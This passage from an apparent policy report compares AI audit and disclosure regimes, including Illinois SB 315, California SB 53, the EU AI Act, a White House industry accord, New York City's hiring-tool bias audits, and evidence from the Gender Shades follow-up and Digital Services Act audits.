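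Lawyers are already advising developers on how to limit the damage an audit report could do them. Cooley warns that regulators could use the report to guide their investigations and that it could become evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that companies review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest a trial audit before the first compulsory one. A trial audit could get a fault corrected a year or more early, but the public might never hear of the fault.

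Illinois could fairly easily close the gap between a finding and a remedy. It could require the developer to publish a reply to each material deviation, naming the person responsible for fixing it and a deadline, and require the next auditor to report whether the company did what it said it would.

### California and New York rely on disclosure

The Illinois law follows a template from two other states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to large developers above the same revenue threshold and require them to publish a safety framework, issue reports on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

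Neither state requires an audit. As Latham & Watkins explain, a developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks, but it sets that policy itself. Someone other than an auditor therefore has to discover that a developer has broken its promises. An employee might report it, or the Attorney General's staff might notice that two documents contradict each other. An incident report could also reveal the fault, but only after the incident.

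The law firms disagree about when New York counts a risk as catastrophic. Levi and colleagues say the threshold is 100 deaths or serious injuries, while Latham & Watkins say it is 50, as in the other two states. New York has amended its law since first passing it, so a company near the threshold should read the amended text (S.8828) rather than rely on a summary.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach as a way to learn. Companies hold most of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step and that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. Without that capacity, the state could not check most of the disclosures.

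### The EU's conformity assessment and code of practice

The EU AI Act covers the résumé tool itself. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The provider usually does this assessment itself, without an outside examiner.

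The Act lists eight areas in which a system's use can make it high-risk, including hiring, education and policing. Under Article 43, providers in seven of them assess their own systems. For the eighth, biometrics (such as face recognition), a provider needs an outside body to assess the system unless it has fully applied the official technical standards. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure for that product, which often involves an outside body.

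Self-assessment still produces a document that an auditor or regulator can use. The résumé vendor would have to check its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, then issue a declaration that the tool complies. The declaration must include the signatory's name, job and signature, so the authorities know who signed it if the tool turns out to breach the Act.

The EU also does better than Illinois on remedies. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it at once, and inform the companies that use it. If a national authority finds that a system breaches the Act and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it sets a correction deadline of no more than 15 working days. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Providers that breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or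 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The weakness in this process is that it starts with the vendor's own assessment. If that assessment misses the 0.73, no one has a duty to correct it until an employer, an applicant or an authority notices. The rules also do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other listed uses, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

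#### The code for general-purpose models

The company that makes the language model has separate duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. The Commission supported a code of practice that shows how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has the legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

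The safety chapter concerns only the most powerful models. A company that signs it promises to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model. It also promises to say who in the company oversees the risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who provides assurance that the controls work, much like the three lines of defence. Independent evaluators should test the models, with exceptions such as when a company has searched early enough and found nobody qualified. These evaluators test the model's capabilities and safeguards, which is narrower than auditing whether the company kept all its promises.

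### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far preferred promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
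- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the faults it finds.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the faults.

The accord makes the board committee responsible for the remedy, which SB 315 doesn't do. But it creates no legal duty, though Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". If the committee ignores a finding, nobody outside the company can force it to act.

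The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it "will aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

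The auditor arrives up to a month before the standards for the controls it will check, which is a little odd, and the company writes those standards itself. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audit has no deadline. The board committee could therefore hold its first meeting with no audit report to discuss.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work. SB 315 at least requires auditors to demonstrate competence and bars financial interests between auditor and developer.

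*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This is stronger language than the accord uses, and the accord provides no penalty for such a failure.

### How the schemes compare

In the table, "large developers" are those above the states' thresholds for computing power and revenue.

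| Scheme | Duty-holder | Stage covered | Auditor | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Testing, release, and use and monitoring, including the developer's own use | Independent firm that the developer hires every year, from 2028 | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | Much the same | None required | Framework and reports on new models | Up to $1 million |
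| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Much the same | None required | Framework and reports on new models | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU conformity assessment | Provider of a high-risk system | Design to release, and again after a substantial change | Usually the provider itself | Entry in an EU database for most listed uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal from sale |
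| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most powerful models that sign it | Training to monitoring | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries where needed to deal with the risks | None for leaving the code; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the duties behind it |
| White House accord | The six signatories | Training, release and use | Firm or evaluator that the company hires | No stated duty | None |

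No row in the table has both a compulsory outside audit and a legal deadline for correcting what the auditor finds. Illinois requires the audit, and the EU sets deadlines for correction but lets most providers of high-risk systems audit themselves.

### Voluntary commitments or binding rules

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can make them quickly and change them when they turn out to be wrong. The signatories of the White House accord promised to hire auditors within about three months. Pritzker signed SB 315 before the accord existed, yet the law's first audits come a year after the accord's auditors are due to start. Legislators also face what Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI changes so fast that an early law may entrench rules that don't work, but a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. The vice president made a related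 case at the White House signing, which Robles (2026) summarises in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

Some of the delay in Illinois is useful, however. MultiState says it gives the field about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law requires. The accord's signatories have to choose auditors from today's small supply.

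The best argument for binding rules is that a voluntary promise is hard to keep when keeping it could lose a company customers. Suppose an auditor finds a fault that would take four months to correct. If the company waits, customers may leave for a rival that releases its model anyway, and the company's voluntary commitment gives that rival no reason to wait. A law can impose the same delay on both of them, and on companies that never signed anything. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, argues for acting early, saying that the law puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

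The public seems unconvinced that AI companies can be left to police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken shortly before the accord, in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

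Some developers also say they want legislation. In June 2026 OpenAI published a federal plan, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains would write recent and pending state laws into a federal statute. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for democratic processes to decide how to govern AI systems. A company that already complies with the state laws would lose little from such a statute and might gain a single set of rules. The accord also acknowledges that its measures may eventually belong in law.

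The three state laws share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Latham & Watkins expect companies that comply with the first two to need only modest changes before the Illinois audits begin. Opponents' complaint about the burden of a different law in every state is therefore weak for these three. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that it designates as equivalent, if that also requires independent audits. The accord would probably not qualify, because it is not a federal law, regulation or guidance document.

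In practice the two approaches overlap. SB 315 lets a developer write its own framework, then penalises it for breaking that framework. This keeps much of the flexibility that supporters of voluntary commitments want, but it also lets a developer reduce its legal risk by promising less. Requiring minimum content in the frameworks would limit this problem, and lawmakers could raise the minimum as the evidence improves.

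The evidence so far supports binding rules most strongly for the steps after the audit. Nobody yet knows the best test for a dangerous capability, so there is good reason to let companies and auditors experiment. There seems to be no similar reason to let a company decide whether to publish an adverse finding or when to respond to it.

### Who is liable if the auditor misses a fault?

Suppose the auditor of the résumé tool had opened only half the logs and reported an impact ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.73, and rejected applicants later discovered the true figure and sued.

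The vendor and the employer keep any liability they have after an audit. The audit may help their defence by showing they took some care, and California's SB 813 makes certain audits relevant to that question in injury cases. If the vendor loses, it can try to recover its losses from the auditor for breach of contract or negligence. Their contract may cap the amount, sometimes at the auditor's fee.

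The vendor's claim against the auditor would depend on what the auditor had agreed to check and what it had received. An auditor that had all the logs and ignored half of them would have little defence. But the vendor could hardly blame the auditor for relying on the logs it was given if the vendor had deleted the other half without saying so.

The applicants themselves would find it much harder to sue the auditor. When a careless report causes financial loss, American courts generally let people sue its writer only if the writer knew that they, or a small group including them, would rely on it. A rejected applicant has probably never heard of the audit. The rules are more generous for physical injury, where a firm that takes on a safety check for someone else can owe a duty to the people the check should protect. That could matter after the kind of catastrophe SB 315 covers, but it is uncertain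 how courts would apply either rule to an AI audit.

SB 315 sets civil penalties for developers but none for an auditor that signs a careless or even a false report. It leaves other laws in force, so claims against the auditor for negligence or fraud remain possible. California's AB 1405 lets the state remove an auditor from its register, which may deter carelessness but doesn't compensate anyone harmed by it.

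An audit of a company's procedures can miss faults in its product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, was approving its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a body had no general duty to inspect the implants or make surprise visits, though it did have to act on signs that something was wrong. The court left damages to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. An AI auditor that reviews only policies and minutes could likewise do everything its contract required, miss a fault in the model, and learn only years later whether a court thinks it should have examined the model.

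## What happened when New York City required bias audits

Illinois's first compulsory audits are more than a year away, but New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring tools since 5 July 2023. Researchers and a state auditor found that few employers published an audit, and that the city hardly checked the employers that did.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score or classify people, or make recommendations about them, when an employer or employment agency uses the result to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interprets that phrase narrowly in its final rule. A tool qualifies only if the employer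 relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor can't have helped build, use or distribute the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor.

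The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before it uses the tool, and keep it there for at least six months after the last use. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the employer can usually refuse.

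Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In one hypothetical example in DCWP's rule, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 in the audit. Under Local Law 144, that employer could keep using the tool once it had published the figure, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

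### The employer's duty and the vendor's data

All these duties fall on the employer or employment agency. In its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP tells employers to "ensure a bias audit was done". The law does not require the vendor that built the tool to commission an audit or help with one.

Wright and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. A city can regulate employers within its boundaries but has little power over software companies based elsewhere, and employment discrimination law concerns decisions that employers make. This is awkward because neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data or the workings of its model. In a responsibility matrix, the employer would be accountable for a task it can't do without the vendor.

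DCWP wrote its rule expecting employers to turn to vendors for audits. In the rule's first example, an employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor the applicant records it has collected from several customers. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

Pooling can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose the résumé tool passes 50 of 100 men at one company but only 30 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.60. The vendor combines these records with those of nine other companies with the same numbers of applicants, where half the men and half the women pass. Across the ten companies, 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women pass, which gives a ratio of 0.96. The first company can comply with the rule by publishing the 0.96, without disclosing its own ratio of 0.60 to applicants.

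### Few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They searched between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, and spent up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

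The study can't show whether the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a report were breaking the law. An employer with no report may not use a hiring tool, or it may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the tool's score doesn't carry enough weight for the law to apply. Two companies could use identical software and only one of them need an audit, depending on how their recruiters treat the score, which outsiders can't see. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count only the employers that comply.

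The employers' replies support this caution. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it complied by not using such tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. Another had posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also included employers already known to have posted reports, which would make compliance look more common than it was. On the other hand, the students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email.

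Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, about 16 months to early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, published by employers, vendors and auditors. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, while more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report. The gap is very large, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because some of that software may not score anyone.

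The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Some companies posted each year's audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. A rejected applicant who sued two years later might therefore struggle to find the audit results from when she applied.

### Why the published results look so good

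The 18 employer reports in *Null Compliance* included 13 different audits, with 386 impact ratios between them. Only nine of those ratios were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

Auditors doubt that most hiring tools treat groups similarly. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study (Groves and colleagues, 2024) said many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.80. Several of these auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to post the audit. *Null Compliance* describes one employer that had taken its report down before the students began searching. A saved copy shows ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though the employer may have removed the report because it no longer used the tool in New York.

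The law gives employers a reason to behave this way. A published ratio of 0.70 has no consequences under Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines. Employers therefore gain from publishing good results but may be safer breaking the law than publishing bad ones. The interviews record only auditors' recollections, and auditors might benefit if people think the tools are biased. Still, their account fits the incentives and the published figures.

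#### What the audits leave out

An honest audit that does only what the rule requires can still miss a serious disparity. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for using measures that don't match how employers use the tools, such as the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1, or perfect equality. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 140 men and 60 women, women's chance of an interview is 0.43 times men's.

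Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The auditor has to report how many applicants this applies to but can leave them out of the ratios. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for the missing answers, they found that the tools' ratios could often fall below 0.80.

An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This excludes ratios too uncertain to mean much, but *Null Compliance* found that it removed 20 per cent of the impact ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups. One audit gave no impact ratios by race.

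When there are too few real applicants for a meaningful calculation, the rule lets auditors use "test data", meaning any data that doesn't come from real use of the tool. The summary must include the source of the data and the reason the auditor needed it. Using test data is reasonable for a new tool, but Gerchick and colleagues found problems with how auditors used it. A good result on invented CVs also can't show what happened to real applicants.

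Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rule also mostly leaves auditors to decide how they get access to the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Some of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that less scrupulous firms would use this freedom to pick favourable data.

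Gerchick and colleagues report that Groves and colleagues also studied the public comments on the draft rules and concluded that industry lobbying had influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the omission of disability, pregnancy and age.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had mostly waited for complaints. In September 2024 it told a reporter that it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), which summarises the Comptroller's review, says DCWP received "very few" over the two years.

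The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line, about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

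Better call handling would help, but applicants would still need to know that an employer used a tool before they could complain. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit, summary or notice. Most people learn that a tool was used from the notice, so an employer that breaks the notice rule is also less likely to face a complaint.

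#### One problem or seventeen

DCWP reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt say these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Their consultancy advises employers on such audits and may gain from stricter enforcement.

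DCWP's staff had tools that might have closed some of this gap, but DLA Piper says they did not follow the department's enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. Someone who checks only whether a web page contains an audit will not find out whether the auditor has a financial tie to the vendor.

The 17 violations are possible rather than proven, and one company may account for several. The comparison is good evidence that the city's checks were weak, but it can't show how many employers should have published an audit and didn't, because all 32 companies had published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found. If even companies that tried to comply had this many apparent faults, a regulator should probably look harder at those that published nothing.

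Sources disagree about whether DCWP could investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's review found that the law allows proactive enforcement, but that DCWP rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems better, because nothing in the text of Local Law 144 makes a penalty depend on a complaint.

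### The city's response and the following year

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised to write clearer instructions for complaints, improve training and record-keeping, review audits more closely, and regularly use the technology office's experts.

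The department refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some of them. These were arguably the most important recommendations, because the department sees no evidence of widespread violations and is unlikely to change its mind without looking for them.

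New leadership may change this. Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and chose Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run DCWP. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the new administration's first actions, which targeted hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions rather than hiring tools. By November the department had more money and staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine has also outlined a strategy for AI that relies on enforcing existing laws.

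Local Law 144 seems to have produced few results of this kind so far. The Washington Legal Foundation's August 2026 account of the law mentions no fines or amendments, and none appear to have become public since. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but does not change the 2021 law.

### Better audits or a better law?

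Some of these failures are within an auditor's power to fix, but the ones that kept most audits out of sight are not.

| Cause of failure | What a better audit could do | What needs a better law or regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them | Nothing, because an auditor never sees a tool the employer has ruled out | A wider definition, or a duty to declare every screening tool and explain any claimed exemption |
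| Narrow criteria | Compare groups at the cut-off the employer uses; add age and disability where there is data | Making those tests compulsory, and requiring a response to a low ratio |
| Missing and pooled data | Show how far missing answers could move the ratio; give each employer its own figures | A duty on vendors to supply records, where a state or country has power over them |
| Enforcement driven by complaints | Nothing | Spot checks, and a public register where employers must file every audit |

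Even the improvements in the middle column may have to be required by law. Auditors can already test more than the minimum, since the rule only sets out what an audit must include "at a minimum". But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor, and each extra test could produce evidence for a lawsuit. An auditor that insisted on thorough audits would probably lose clients to one that didn't.

Adding a pass mark to the law would not be enough either. If the city banned tools with an impact ratio below 0.80, employers with bad results would have an even stronger reason to say that their recruiters make the real decision. Before setting a pass mark, the city would need to widen the definition and start checking. It could also offer employers some legal protection for publishing a bad result and correcting it promptly. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered such a safe harbour.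 A safe harbour would probably lead employers to publish more bad results, but it might weaken the claims of people the tool had already rejected.

Illinois and Connecticut have since chosen different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions. New York's audit law creates no such duty. Connecticut's law, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, covers a tool when its output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so an employer could not avoid the law simply by giving a recruiter's opinion equal weight. Neither law requires a bias audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's description. But Connecticut lets courts consider an employer's testing for bias when someone sues, which gives employers some reason to test and keep the results.

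## Judging whether audits and reports change what developers do

New York City's bias-audit law led to some published figures, but there is little sign that employers or vendors changed their hiring tools. Anyone judging an audit can ask, in order, whether the auditor found a fault, whether anyone disclosed it, whether the developer corrected it, and whether other companies changed their conduct to avoid the same finding.

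| Step | Evidence needed | Comparison that would show the audit was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Found | A finding against a stated criterion, with data that someone else could recheck | What the company already knew from its own tests and complaints |
| Disclosed | A dated report that names the product and reached someone able to act | What the company had said about the same fault before the audit |
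| Corrected | A re-test of the new version against the same criterion | Similar products that nobody audited, over the same period |
| Others changed | Changes in rival products, contracts or testing routines | Companies that faced no prospect of such an audit |

Suppose an auditor calculates a women's impact ratio of 0.73 for the résumé-screening tool, and a year later the ratio is 0.84. If unaudited rival tools went from 0.74 to 0.82 over the same year, perhaps because they had all moved to a better language model, the audit probably explains only about 0.03 of the 0.11 rise, though the vendor and the auditor may both want credit for all of it. Luck can also play a part. If the auditor picked the tool because of one very bad half-year, the next half-year would probably have been better even without an audit.

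Random assignment deals with both problems, as it did in the Gujarat pollution trial, but there seems to be no comparable trial of AI audits. The next best evidence is often a dated record, such as a message in which the head of product orders retraining the week after the auditor's report and cites the report as the reason.

Companies may also act before the auditor arrives, as AstraZeneca's managers did, so the comparison should start before anyone announces the audit.

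### The face-analysis follow-up

The best-known before-and-after study of an AI audit is now dated, since it covers products from 2017 and 2018. The original audit, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that guessed people's gender from photographs. The photographs were of members of parliament, chosen to balance sex and skin tone. The programs made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies the results privately in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

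*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. In the table, the gap is the percentage-point difference between each product's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
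| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three audited companies released new versions within about seven months of hearing from the researchers. Most of the improvement was for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that the audit led to the changes than the timing alone.

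The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose the audited companies at random, and a large company that already wanted to sell a better product might have improved it without an audit.

The size of the improvement also depends on how one measures it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent, while Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17 per cent.

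Still, the audit does well on the first three steps. The researchers found a fault, named the companies and confirmed a correction by re-testing. There is less evidence that other companies changed. Six months after publication, Amazon's and Kairos's products still had large gaps, although Kairos had responded publicly to the findings.

*Saving Face* (2020) suggests that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks the audits cover. It found that Amazon and Microsoft, whose gender classification had already been publicly audited, had their smallest disparities on that task.

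In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time. These decisions came during large protests over racial justice and after years of campaigning in which activists often cited the audit. The audit probably contributed, but nobody can say how much.

### Which auditors' work had consequences

*Gender Shades* had unusually visible effects for an academic audit. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with examples of audit work by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies.

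| Auditor | Consequences that Birhane and colleagues describe |
|---|---|
| Journalists | The US Justice Department made Facebook stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements; authorities abandoned a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients |
| Campaigners and lawyers for affected people | A court stopped algorithmic cuts to disability benefits in Idaho; the UK dropped algorithms that graded school-leavers and sorted visa applications |
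| Regulators | Fines, including £12.7 million for TikTok's misuse of children's data |
| Academics | Often unclear; sometimes press coverage, a better product or the withdrawal of a dataset |
| Consultancies and law firms working for companies | Mostly unknown, partly because much of the work is confidential |

Birhane and colleagues conclude that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. This is a little unfair to academics, because the study compares hundreds of ordinary papers with the work of two prominent news organisations, ProPublica and The Markup. It also doesn't count the investigations that led to nothing, so it is better at identifying what has worked than at showing how often it works.

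The successful audits had much in common. Journalists and campaigners often started with a complaint from someone affected, named a particular system and took the result to people who could act on it. Academics more often measured a bias and published a paper. Only 14 per cent of abstracts for academic audits of products, models or algorithms mentioned accountability. Birhane and colleagues also found that specific audits achieved more than broad ones, because companies can more easily ignore general criticism.

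It is especially hard to tell what caused a change when a company faces pressure from several sources at once. HireVue, a hiring-software vendor, commissioned an audit of one of its assessments and later stopped using facial analysis. But it announced changes only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. The complaint seems at least as likely a cause as the audit.

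Twitter's decision to stop automatically cropping most image previews is another example. According to Verma and colleagues, both outside researchers and the company's own team had found that the cropping program favoured white faces. The outside researchers made the fault public, and the internal team's finding made it hard for Twitter to dispute.

### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

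Journalists can choose a system that looks suspicious, but they can't make a company open its records. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors that access and requires companies to publish the results. The Act covers the AI that platforms use to recommend posts and decide which ones to remove. In August 2026 the European Commission also added ChatGPT to the services under the Act's strictest rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will have to commission yearly audits of it.

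Article 37 covers platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, sets out its main requirements:

- The company must hire and pay an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act's duties and any official codes of conduct it has joined.
- The auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, accept a fee that depends on the result, or serve for more than ten years in a row.
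- The company must give the auditor the data and access it needs.
- The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a deadline.

The company then has a month to adopt an implementation report, in which it must describe what it will do or explain why it won't follow a recommendation. It must publish both the report and the audit.

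#### What the auditors concluded

In 2024, auditors reviewed 19 services in the first round. Zornetta counts their conclusions on the duties that applied to each service.

| Service | Complied | Partly complied | Did not comply | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Facebook | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
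| AliExpress | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Booking.com | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |

Some auditors found faults that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Zalando's auditor used the company's internal data to recalculate figures in its transparency report and got different numbers. LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems it used to produce its transparency report, so its auditor couldn't verify the figures.

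The auditors said least about some of the most important duties. Facebook's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), gave no verdict on 14 duties that the Commission was already investigating, including whether Facebook had properly assessed and reduced risks to society. EY explained that the Commission might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel (2025) objects in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason. His objection is persuasive, because an auditor can give a verdict on the evidence it has and say what might change that verdict.

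EY also copied its audit criteria from the wording of the law and let Facebook's owner, Meta, interpret unclear terms. The DSA says, for example, that platforms must suspend people who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Meta set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the relevant country. The audit made this public, but EY didn't say whether seven was a reasonable number. In its audit of YouTube, EY expressed no opinion on the design or operation of the platform's algorithms. Holznagel found similar disclaimers in audits by KPMG and Deloitte.

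#### How the platforms answered

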